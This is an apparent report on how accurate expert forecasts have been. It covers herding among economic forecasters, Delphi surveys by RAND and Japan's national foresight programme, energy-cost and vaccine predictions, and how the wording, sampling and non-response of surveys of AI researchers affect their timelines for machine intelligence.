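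Gallo and colleagues' evidence is open to the objection Clements raised against similar tests, that noise in forecasts also makes them drift back towards the average. Meade and Driver (2023), in *Differing behaviours of forecasters of UK GDP growth*, found the same drift among British forecasters from 1997 to 2019. They think it is probably impossible to know whether forecasters drift because they have new private information or because they want to be closer to the consensus. They also found that a minority of forecasters tended to move before the consensus did, so some of the followers may have been learning from better-informed forecasters.

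### The case that herding made the consensus worse

Ferderer and Freedman make the most direct case that herding damaged a consensus. In the Blue Chip survey, the variance of growth forecasts fell by more than 70% between 1977 and 2011, while the consensus became less accurate at horizons of 18 to 24 months. If the economy had simply become more predictable, the errors should have shrunk along with the variance.

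They suggest several reasons forecasters might have become more alike. Economists' theories converged, computer models became easier to share, and a $5,000 annual prize for the most accurate forecaster lost much of its value. By the early 1990s, one forecasting firm was openly sharing its model and encouraging others to start from the Blue Chip consensus. The firm later won the prize twice in three years.

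Ferderer and Freedman acknowledge that this part of their evidence is largely anecdotal. Their data also end soon after the recession of 2008 and 2009, which hardly anyone foresaw. That shock would have made the later forecasts look worse whether or not the forecasters had copied each other. And if economists come to share a model because they find it convincing, they may make the same mistakes without giving other people's forecasts too much weight.

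### Conditions for an informative consensus

A short horizon is the clearest condition for an accurate consensus. For recession years, the consensus overestimated growth by 5.9 points in April of the previous year and by 0.4 points in October of the recession year. Part of the improvement comes from the fact that most of the year is over by October, so much of the outcome is already known. Ferderer and Freedman cite studies that found little predictive power in economic forecasts beyond 18 months.

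The consensus is also more accurate when growth is close to its normal rate, because forecasts tend to start near that rate. But calm periods can make forecasters less attentive. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that forecasters updated faster (a lower *λ*) while the American economy was volatile in the 1970s and early 1980s, then more slowly during the calmer decades that followed. *λ* also fell during recessions, and forecasters updated quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Forecasters respond faster to large, obvious shocks, but this doesn't help them predict those shocks.

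Forecasters who see results frequently can discover that their forecasts have been too high or too low. For most of the economic variables that Bordalo and colleagues studied, the average error was close to zero. Interest rates were an exception, even though forecasters can look them up every day. Between 1992 and 2016, the Philadelphia panel's forecasts of the ten-year rate were on average about half a percentage point too high.

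The *β* for those forecasts was almost exactly zero, so by Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test the panel wasn't slow to update. Bordalo and colleagues think the bias probably arose because interest rates were falling throughout the period and forecasters adjusted only partly to the trend.

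## Past technology forecasts checked against what happened

Researchers check technology forecasts against outcomes far less often than economic ones. Of the technology forecasts that have come due, some were too early and others too late. For example, experts expected fusion power much too soon and cheap wind power much too late.

### How a Delphi survey works

Many of the older forecasts come from Delphi surveys. RAND researchers developed this method in the mid-20th century to get a group's judgement without a meeting, where people may defer to whoever is most senior or talks the most. Experts fill in a questionnaire anonymously. The organisers then tell them the group's median, and usually the range containing the middle half of the answers, and ask them to reconsider. After two or more rounds, the final median is the panel's forecast.

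Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) describes an early and influential expert forecasting survey. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each of the six panels received four questionnaires about two months apart. On average, only 14 or 15 people on a panel answered each one.

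The panel on scientific breakthroughs began by suggesting possible inventions, which produced a list of 49 items. In the second round, members gave probabilities that each would be invented in different periods, and Gordon and Helmer worked out the year in which each person's probability reached 50%. The table shows how the median of these years changed for two items, with the range of the middle half of the answers in brackets.

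| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Widespread use of drugs to change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The median forecast date for drugs that change personality moved 67 years earlier over two rounds, although pharmacology can't have changed much in those few months. Feedback may not explain the whole shift, because Gordon and Helmer also reworded the questions and the panel's membership partly changed. They guessed that the clearer wording had helped narrow the ranges, but were less sure why the medians had moved.

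Their procedure also made it easier to agree with the majority than to disagree. From the third round, they asked only people whose dates differed from the majority's to explain why.

### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

Gordon and Helmer list the breakthroughs in order of the panel's median dates. Reliable weather forecasts are sixth (1975), personality drugs tenth (1983) and gene modification nineteenth (2000). The positions of the other breakthroughs show roughly when the panel expected them.

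The panel's median date for controlled fusion power was between 1983 and 2000, but nobody had built a fusion power station by 2000. The panel also expected limited control of the weather and general immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases in that period, and neither happened. It expected automated language translators by 1975, but the ones that existed then were still crude.

The forecast for gene modification was about right. In 2000, French doctors reported that gene therapy had given working immune systems to babies born with a severe immune deficiency. The panel also expected self-replicating molecules between 1983 and 2000, and chemists made some in the 1980s.

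The panel's successful predictions of organ transplants and effective oral contraceptives were less impressive, because surgeons were already transplanting kidneys in 1964 and the contraceptive pill had been on sale in the United States for several years.

Some of the forecasts are too vague to score. Whether weather forecasts became "reliable" by 1975 depends on how many days ahead they had to cover and how often they could be wrong. Tranquillisers were already popular in 1964, so one reader might say that the prediction about personality drugs had come true before the panel made it, while another might say that no drug yet changes a personality in a chosen way.

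### Sackman's objection

In *Delphi Assessment*, another RAND report, Sackman (1974) argued that Delphi produces conformity, which is then presented as knowledge. In his view, panel members give snap judgements on vague questions, then move towards the median because it is the group's answer. He also argued that nobody is accountable for the result, because the answers are anonymous and the organisers can say that the forecast isn't theirs.

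One of his examples is an experiment, published by McGregor in 1938, in which people predicted how many members the American Communist Party would have in 1936. Without any information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor later gave the same people membership figures for earlier years that were five times too high, and the range narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. Another group saw the correct figures and mostly answered between 33,000 and 38,000. Answers within each group were close together once people had figures, but those based on the inflated figures were wrong by a factor of about five.

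Sackman compares the false figures to Delphi feedback. The comparison is imperfect because McGregor's participants had good reason to trust what they took for real statistics, whereas a Delphi median is openly a summary of opinions. But the experiment does show that close agreement proves little when everyone has seen the same number.

Sackman also mentions a Delphi panel on the 1952 American presidential election. After four rounds, its seven members converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower. One wrong forecast is weak evidence about a method's reliability, and Sackman acknowledges that he has not proved that most Delphi results are unreliable.

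Yokoo and Koshiba's *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* reports the same convergence on a larger scale in a more recent Japanese national survey. In the second round, the range of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, but the median moved for only about a fifth, usually to a date two or three years later. So on many topics the experts' answers moved closer together without changing the collective forecast.

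### What the experiments found

Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate in twelve studies, and less accurate in two, than groups whose members answered alone and had their answers averaged. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one. A few comparisons were ties.

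If Delphi made no difference, a result of at least twelve to two in its favour would occur less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the studies are independent and journals publish failures as readily as successes. The count also doesn't measure how much more accurate the Delphi groups were.

Improvement in a second round does not show that the median feedback caused it, because people might do better simply from thinking about the question again. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, discuss studies that tested this by asking control groups to answer repeatedly without feedback. In those studies, feedback either made no useful difference or made the answers worse.

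Rowe and Wright ran an experiment in which some participants saw the group's average forecast and others saw the reasons behind people's forecasts. Accuracy improved most among those who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the others, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. Rowe and Wright therefore recommend giving panel members everyone's reasons as well as the average.

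The reply to Sackman therefore agrees with part of his argument. Delphi is usually more accurate than a simple average, but showing experts only the median, without reasons, may do little except move their estimates towards it. This matters for large surveys, whose published results are mostly medians, with few reasons given.

The experiments also have a weakness as a guide to expert forecasts, since many used students and almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter. Expertise may change the result. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, separate panels of computing staff and naval personnel each became more accurate over successive rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. This fits experiments on social influence, which found that a group benefits when its better-informed members stick to their answers.

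Agreement within a group can sometimes indicate accuracy. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that the spread of a group's answers was more closely related to its accuracy on short-range predictions than on almanac questions. Nobody knows whether the same relationship holds for predictions about events decades away.

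### Japan's national surveys

Japan has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971. In each of the first five, the organizers asked between 1,300 and 2,500 experts when hundreds of developments, or "topics", would happen over roughly the next thirty years. Panels of experts later judged which topics had happened. The table shows how many had happened about twenty years after each survey. It comes from *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011), a summary by the Japanese research institute 未来工学研究所.

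| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, counts about 70% of topics overall as realised and takes this as a sign that the surveys are fairly reliable. But most of these topics were only partly realised.

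The share of fully realised topics could have fallen without the experts getting worse, because later surveys had more topics about a technology's widespread use, which is harder to judge, and fewer easy ones. In 1971, 24% of the topics had dates in the near future, compared with 2% in 1992.

The 70% figure doesn't measure how accurate the dates were. The judges didn't compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it was often difficult to say exactly when something had happened. A development predicted for 1985 that arrived in 2005 still counts as realised.

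A newer assessment has the same limitation. 未来工学研究所's *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023) covers 1,596 topics from the surveys of the 1990s and early 2000s and again finds that about 70% were fully or partly realised. The assessors first looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then asked experts about the topics they couldn't settle. They could count a topic with an unclear definition as partly realised if it had come true to some extent.

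Vague topics can produce strange verdicts. In 1992, experts predicted that by 2016 human efforts would help to balance the Earth's heat budget. In 2009, the judges decided that this was already partly realised, even though greenhouse gas concentrations were at a record high. Yokoo lists the topic among those that came true more than five years early.

#### A treatment that was always about sixteen years away

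Some of the surveys' dates are clear enough to check. Experts in four consecutive surveys predicted when doctors would be able to prevent cancer from spreading through the body. In some of these surveys, two panels answered the question, so there are two dates.

| Survey | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 and 2003 | 17 and 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 and 2005 | 15 and 18 |
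| 1992 | 2007 and 2011 | 15 and 19 |

None of this had happened by 2009. That year, experts in the ninth survey expected such a drug by 2023 and expected it to be in general use by 2032.

The expected wait stayed about the same from one survey to the next. It should have become shorter each time if the experts had been anchoring on the date from the previous survey. They may have been giving a standard answer for hard medical problems, but good forecasters could also produce this pattern. Suppose a breakthrough has the same chance of arriving each year until it happens, and a 50% chance of arriving within sixteen years. After sixteen years without success, the best forecast is still sixteen more years. There is a one in four chance that nothing will happen for 32 years, so repeated postponements don't prove bias.

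In the sixth survey, the experts' median forecast for when livestock could be cloned from a body cell was 2015. Soon after they answered, in February 1997, Scottish scientists announced that they had already done it with Dolly the sheep. As Yokoo points out, a median can fail to reflect the few people who see a breakthrough coming. But it also leaves out the few who wrongly expect one, and nobody knew beforehand whether those who expected cloning sooner were right.

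### Energy costs

Energy researchers often ask experts what a technology will cost in a given year, and the answers are easier to check than most milestone forecasts. If experts overestimate future costs, they will also predict that the technology becomes cheap later than it does.

In a 2021 paper, Meng and colleagues compared experts' forecasts of energy technology costs with actual costs in 2019. They also tested simple statistical models, which assumed that costs fall by a steady percentage either every year or each time total production doubles.

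The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The models' 90% confidence ranges were also much more likely to contain the actual cost. So the experts were too confident as well as too pessimistic. But the models also underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think that policies and market changes across the energy sector made costs fall faster than past data suggested.

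Wiser and colleagues surveyed wind-power experts in 2015 and again in 2020. In the first survey, the median forecast was for costs to fall 24–30% by 2030 and 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind power. Costs fell far faster than that over the next five years. In the second survey, the experts expected a further fall of 37–49% by 2050, which would take costs to about half the level the first survey had predicted for 2050.

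The two surveys forecast similar percentage declines from different starting costs. If the cost at the time of the first survey is set to 100, the first survey's forecast for 2050 was about 62 and the second's was about 31. If 31 is 43% below the cost at the time of the second survey, that cost must have been about 54. By these figures, costs had fallen very roughly 45% in five years, more than the first panel had expected in 35 years. The experts accepted the lower costs but were only slightly more optimistic about further percentage declines.

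### Vaccines and vehicles

In June 2020, Kane, Broomell, Kimmelman and colleagues asked 28 vaccine experts when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the general public. The typical best guess was September or October 2021, and the typical guess for the earliest possible date was June 2021. Every American state had opened vaccination to all adults by 19 April 2021, so both guesses were too late for the United States, the best guess by about five months. Many other countries had to wait longer, so the size of the error varies by country.

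Earlier vaccines were a poor guide to how long a COVID-19 vaccine would take. Governments urgently wanted one and paid companies to manufacture vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, and the virus was so widespread that trials produced results quickly. The experts still had good reason for caution, since the fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years.

Forecasts of self-driving vehicles, by contrast, have moved later. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed industry leaders in 2021 and 2023 and found that their expected dates had slipped by two or three years on average, so the wait they expected was no shorter in 2023 than it had been in 2021.

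Some of the forecast dates haven't arrived yet, so the shift to later forecasts shows only that the industry came to think its earlier dates were too early. A forecast could also be right or badly wrong depending on how many taxis and cities count as "large-scale" use. The American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix in 2020, but the forecast in the later McKinsey survey was around 2030 for large-scale use of such taxis. The people surveyed also work in an industry that needs investors, which gives them a reason to name early dates.

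### Are experts always too optimistic?

People often say that experts expect new technology too soon. The table tests that claim against the clearer cases.

| Forecast | Median forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators (RAND, 1964) | By 1975 | Only crude ones by 1975 | Too early |
| Fusion power (RAND, 1964) | 1983–2000 | No power station by 2000 | Too early |
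| Correcting some hereditary defects (RAND, 1964) | 2000 | Success reported in 2000 | About right |
| Preventing the spread of cancer (Japan, 1977) | 1993 | Not by 2009 | Too early |
| Large, highly efficient solar cells made of amorphous silicon (Japan, 1987) | 1998 | Not by 2009 | Too early |
| HIV vaccine (Japan, 1992) | 2003 | Not by 2009 | Too early |
| Cloning livestock from a body cell (Japan, sixth survey) | 2015 | Announced in 1997 | Too late |
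| Energy technology costs in 2019 (Meng and colleagues) | Mostly too high | Costs fell faster | Too late |
| Wind-power costs (Wiser and colleagues, 2015) | 24–30% lower by 2030 | Roughly 45% lower by 2020 | Too late |
| COVID-19 vaccine for the public (2020) | September–October 2021 | April 2021 in the United States | Too late |
| Self-driving vehicles (McKinsey, 2021) | Various dates | Dates slipped 2–3 years by 2023 | Probably too early |

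The claim is clearly false as a general rule, but the table can't show which error is more common because it includes only forecasts that somebody found interesting enough to write about. In 2013, Fye, Charbonneau, Hay and Mullins studied a broader collection of technology forecasts and found that they were about as likely to be too early as too late. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

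With so few cases, one can make almost any theory of the errors fit after the event, including one based on the type of technology. Experts seem to underestimate how quickly costs often fall when factories make large numbers of the same product, and they may overestimate progress on problems that need a scientific breakthrough. But cloning needed a breakthrough and came early.

#### How the date of the check affects the result

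Even a careful check can mislead if it is made before all the forecasts are due. Yokoo reports that the 1992 Japanese survey predicted dates after 2010 for 46 life science topics. By the end of 2009, judges considered 29 of them at least partly realised. The result could be mistaken for strong evidence that the experts were too pessimistic, because the check came too early to show whether any of the other topics would be late.

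However, the other 17 forecasts weren't due yet, so the only error that could show up at that point was a milestone arriving before its forecast date. Looking only at overdue milestones has the opposite problem, since all of those forecasts were too early by definition. A fair check would count how many forecasts in a batch had come true by their dates, once all of them were due.

By comparison, only one or two of the distant topics in energy and in space had arrived early by the same date. The life-science experts were therefore probably too cautious relative to their colleagues in those fields, unless the life-science judges were more generous.

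### Forecasts more than ten years ahead

In a 2019 review, Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that we don't know how accurate they tend to be. Most were too vague to score, and few came with a probability, so a reader can't tell whether the forecaster thought something was nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not. Researchers also rarely compared the forecasts with a simple rule, such as assuming that a trend would continue.

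*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 technology predictions. In 2002, Albright had eight experts judge whether they had come true. The experts considered about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which published Muehlhauser's review, considered Albright's method reasonable.

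Sackman objected that asking experts whether earlier experts were right only checks one set of opinions against another. This objection seems too strict for a question like whether livestock cloning exists, where any competent judge would give the same answer, but it is serious for topics like the Earth's heat budget.

In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling later asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi study to review their own predictions. Although they had reason to be lenient, they still judged the forecasts over-optimistic, and many had lost faith in the project.

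Most forecasts are never checked against what happened. *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), an article by professional futurists, explains that many forecasts belong to clients and remain confidential. Clients also act on a forecast soon after they get it, so they have little reason to pay for a check twenty years later. The forecasts that get checked tend to be public and famous, and they may be better or worse than the rest.

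A survey can also miss an important development by never asking about it, and a realisation rate doesn't reflect such omissions. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that their method couldn't anticipate truly unexpected breakthroughs.

Long-range forecasts can be scored properly if the questions are precise and the answers include probabilities. In a 2023 paper, Tetlock and colleagues scored such forecasts, which experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about world politics up to 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Both kinds of event are rare, so a forecaster who expected almost nothing to change would also have done fairly well, but that strategy is much less useful for a fast-changing technology.

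## What surveys of AI researchers asked and what they answered

Many older technology forecasts were vague and gave no probabilities. The main surveys of AI researchers define their milestones and ask for probabilities, but the definitions are so demanding that machines could take over most paid work without meeting them.

### Every task and every occupation

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore any advantage of simply being human, such as being accepted as a jury member, and to think about what is feasible, not what people adopt. Respondents also had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so their dates leave out the chance that something like a war halts research.

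Suppose machines do everything better and more cheaply than people except find leaks behind walls, which plumbers still do better. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has not arrived. It still hasn't arrived if machines become better at finding leaks but cost twice as much as a plumber. It arrives once they are both better and cheaper, even if every household still hires plumbers to find leaks.

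Other respondents were asked about full automation of labour instead. An occupation is fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than people, and labour is fully automated when this is true of every occupation. These respondents first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and for an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become fully automatable. They did not get the instruction about disruption.

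The 2023 respondents' 50% date for full automation was 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI, even though the two milestones look almost identical. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but differences in how they asked the two questions may explain much of the gap.

### Surveys since 1972

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) counted 19 surveys about when human-level AI would arrive. In the earliest, from 1972, Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists when machines would reach adult human intelligence. Most answers were split fairly evenly between 20, 50 and more than 50 years, so the median was 50 years.

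The table shows seven of the surveys. "Years ahead" is the time from the survey to its middle date.

| Survey | Answers collected | Replies | Response rate | What machines must do | Middle date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie | 1972 | 67 | – | Match adult human intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | About 27 |
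| AI Impacts | May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mostly September–October 2019 | 524 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 | 41 |
| AI Impacts | June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 | 37 |
| AI Impacts | October 2023 | 2,778 | About 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 | 24 |
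| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | 18 |

The latest results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the 2024 survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the group's 2023 survey had more respondents. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, which reduced the number of replies from 2,052 to 1,580. The survey's forecast for full automation of labour was 2098.

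The move in the median date from 2040 in the 2013 survey to 2061 in the 2016 one doesn't necessarily mean that experts became much more pessimistic, because the 2013 survey, by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, asked about a much easier milestone. A machine that could do most jobs as well as a typical worker would meet their definition but might be decades short of meeting the one AI Impacts used in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) points out that surveys with weaker definitions should produce earlier dates, other things being equal.

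Müller and Bostrom also surveyed different people, combining four groups. Of their 170 respondents, 72 came from conferences on artificial general intelligence, whose participants tend to take the idea more seriously than most researchers. The median was 2040 in that group and 2050 among respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers.

### One survey, several dates

Sources can give different dates for the same survey. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years, which gives 2061. They gave 2057 instead when comparing their results with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had reported medians of 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. A footnote refers to the difference between the two surveys' medians, so 2057 is probably the median of the respondents' individual dates, while 2061 is the point where their average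 curve crosses 50%.

Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 HLMI date and got 2058. They described each respondent's curve with two numbers, one for its shape and one for its scale, and built the group's curve from the median of each. This changed the date by only three years, but the effect can be larger. Grace and colleagues had reported a forecast of 2049 for AI writing a bestselling book, whereas Zhang and colleagues give 2059 as the 2016 forecast for a *New York Times* bestseller.

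Rounding can also change a date. Adding the 2022 forecast of 37 years to 2022 gives 2059, the date Portfolio reports, but Grace and colleagues give 2060. The survey ran mid-year, so rounding could easily produce either date. For full automation of labour, the paper on the 2016 survey gives 120 years in its summary and 122 in its results.

These differences are too small to cast doubt on the move between 2022 and 2023, which was 12 or 13 years depending on the source. But they are as large as the whole change between 2016 and 2022, when the date moved from 2061 to 2059 or 2060, so that earlier change is weak evidence that researchers' expectations shifted.

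### Who is missing

A researcher can be missing from these surveys because nobody invited her, because she ignored the invitation, or because she skipped the question.

AI Impacts invites people who published at leading AI venues in the previous year. In 2016 and 2022 it used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues. Someone who trains the most advanced models at a company but publishes nothing isn't invited. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its 2024 sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues it uses.

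It is hard to say how much this matters. Portfolio also reports that the median member of another expert panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies. If the companies' staff share some of their leaders' optimism, including more of them in the survey would make its dates earlier. These staff may know about results that other researchers haven't seen, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress.

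Sarma and colleagues mention that surveys may be biased in the other direction by including too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think AI is a dead end are less likely to spend their careers on it, so even a survey that every AI researcher answered might have this bias.

#### People who don't reply

In 2024, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people to take its survey, and about 90% didn't reply. Suppose 10 of 100 invited researchers reply, and half of those 10 expect HLMI by 2042. If only 40% of the other 90 expect it by then, the total is 5 + 36 = 41 out of 100, so the median for the whole group is later than the published 2042. Inviting more people wouldn't correct this, because the same kind of person would reply.

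Grace and colleagues tried to prevent such a bias in 2016. They kept the survey to 12 minutes, offered payment, and promised confidentiality. They also left the subject out of the invitation, so researchers with strong views about human-level AI had no special reason to open the survey.

They also compared their respondents with a random sample of 399 researchers who hadn't replied. The two groups were similar in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin. But they found that neither citations nor seniority predicted a respondent's HLMI date, so similarity on those two is almost no evidence that the groups had similar views. The match on country is more reassuring, because answers differed greatly depending on where people had studied.

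Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had weaker citation records than non-respondents and were more likely to work in academia, but they saw no worrying sign of bias overall. In the 2023 survey, most groups that Grace and colleagues checked responded at similar rates. Such checks cannot compare the timelines of respondents and non-respondents, because non-respondents never gave any.

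A survey's response rate can also overstate how many people answered a particular question. Of the 524 people who replied to Zhang and colleagues, 214 didn't answer the forecasting questions. Some may have found them impossible to answer, and a technical error left some questions out of the surveys sent to part of the sample. The 2060 date came from 289 people, or 11% of the 2,652 the researchers contacted.

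### Changed minds or changed samples

AI Impacts invites a new set of authors to each survey. If the median date changes between surveys, researchers may have changed their minds, or the respondents may be different people with different views.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey to ask for new forecasts. They received 84 replies and could match 49 usable ones to the earlier answers. The date by which this group saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2062 to 2076, so the wait they expected grew from 46 years to 57. The change wasn't statistically significant, and in a group this small it could have been due to chance.

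Zhang and colleagues got a date of 2060 from the researchers they contacted for the first time, close to their recalculated 2016 figure of 2058. They describe this as stability. But the new respondents were asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks instead of every task. If opinion had stayed the same, this easier milestone should have had an earlier date. The result is therefore also compatible with the panel's move towards later dates. A change of wording can't explain that move, because the 49 panel members answered the original question both times.

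No such panel exists for the much larger move from 2060 to 2047. A change in who answered could have contributed. In 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those with one from North America put it 74 years away. Grace and colleagues found that the Asian-educated group also gave significantly earlier dates in 2022 and 2023. If more of them reply, the overall date will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind.

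A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain most of the move. Suppose the overall forecast were an average of those two groups' forecasts, which were 44 years apart. To bring it 13 years earlier, the Asian-educated share would have to rise by 13/44, or about 30 percentage points, in little more than a year.

The evidence for changed minds in 2023 is fairly good in other ways too:

- AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those in the earlier rounds.
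- Respondents from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML, so adding the venues made little difference.
- The date for full automation of labour also moved earlier, by 48 years.
- Among respondents who named years for set probabilities, the change in the HLMI date was highly significant (*p* = 0.0001).

The researchers' views of the past changed less than their forecasts. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. Their forecast dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023. But they greatly shortened their forecast for the most distant and abstract milestone, possibly because of a general impression, in the year after ChatGPT came out, that AI was moving fast.

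The five-year move between 2023 and 2024 is weaker evidence that researchers changed their minds. It is smaller, and the response rate fell from about 15% to 10%, so a change in who replied could explain more of it. The dates for full automation of labour are less steady than those for HLMI. They went from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for full automation moved later while the date for HLMI moved earlier.

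### Is AI always twenty years away?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 predictions made since 1950 to test the idea that forecasters always put human-level AI about twenty years away. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, the most common range. Predictions by experts and non-experts looked much like each other and like older predictions that had already failed.

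People had chosen to make most of these predictions in public. There is more demand for a book predicting AI in 20 years than for one predicting it in 150, and 20 years is also too far away for many readers to check. Surveys include people who would never have volunteered a date, which may be one reason respondents to the 2016 to 2022 surveys predicted much longer waits than Armstrong and Sotala's usual range.

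The surveys don't fit well with the joke that AI is always the same number of years away. If they did, the median date would move one year later every year. Between 2016 and 2022 the date hardly moved, so the wait shrank from 45 years to 37, roughly in line with the passing of time. By the end of 2024 the wait had fallen to 18 years. Only about two and a half years of that 19-year drop came from time passing, and the rest came from the median date moving earlier.

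However, the last two surveys, with waits of 24 and 18 years, fall inside the range of 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala found to be so popular. People gave similar answers in the 1960s and 1980s and were wrong, but a correct forecast would also fall in this range when the milestone is 15 to 25 years away. If researchers' views don't change, a survey at the end of 2026 should give a wait of about 16 years. If that survey and the next one both give 18 or 20 years, the joke will start to apply, because the predicted date will be moving back as time passes.

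Even then, the forecasters might not be at fault. As with the Japanese forecasts of a treatment to stop cancer spreading, good forecasters would predict the same wait in every survey if the breakthrough were equally likely to happen in any year.

### A standing panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly for its expert panel, LEAP, so the results can show more directly whether experts change their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys that track the beliefs of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public.

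The institute chose and invited several hundred experts instead of writing to every author at a conference. Some are policy researchers, and others work at AI companies, whose staff a survey of published authors can easily miss. A separate group of superforecasters answers the same questions. This design has its own weaknesses. The results depend partly on whom the organisers consider an expert, and people who agree to answer questions about AI every month are probably unusually interested in it. Members can also read the panel's published results before they answer again.

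The panel's long-range questions include one about AI's effect on society. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". That answer can't be converted into a date for HLMI, because a technology can transform society, as electricity did, without doing every task better and more cheaply than people.

According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than LEAP's experts in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts think generative AI could assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate is 10%. The gap may come from what the experts know about AI, or from the enthusiasm that led many of them to work on it.

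## How question wording and calculation move the date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents different versions of its questions, so its surveys also test the effect of wording. Two large random groups should hold similar views on average, so if their answers are far apart, the difference almost certainly comes from the questions.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

In 2023, 875 people answered the fixed-probabilities version of the HLMI question, which asked how many years until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Another 837 answered the fixed-years version, which asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The table shows the middle answers, from Adamczewski.

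| Chance of HLMI | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years |
| 30% | – | 20 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 40 years |
| 90% | 50 years | – |

People who gave probabilities put HLMI twice as far away as people who named years, at both the 10% and the 50% points.

The same thing happened with narrower milestones. Of the people who gave probabilities, half thought there was at most a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043. Of those who named years, only about 15% said the chance would reach 50% in 2043 or later.

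It isn't clear why the wording changes the answers. The fixed-years version mentions particular periods, and someone with no firm view might spread her probabilities across them. That can't be the whole explanation. The median answer for the 50-year period was 90% for retail salespeople and 10% for full automation of labour, so respondents were clearly thinking about the milestone too.

Grace and colleagues report 17 and 34 years for these two groups, rather than 20 and 40. They calculated these figures from aggregate distributions, not median answers. In the fixed-years group, the mean probabilities were 34.7% for 20 years and 54.6% for 40 years, both higher than the medians of 30% and 50%. A straight line between the two means crosses 50% at about 35 years, so using means instead of medians explains most of the difference between 40 and 34.

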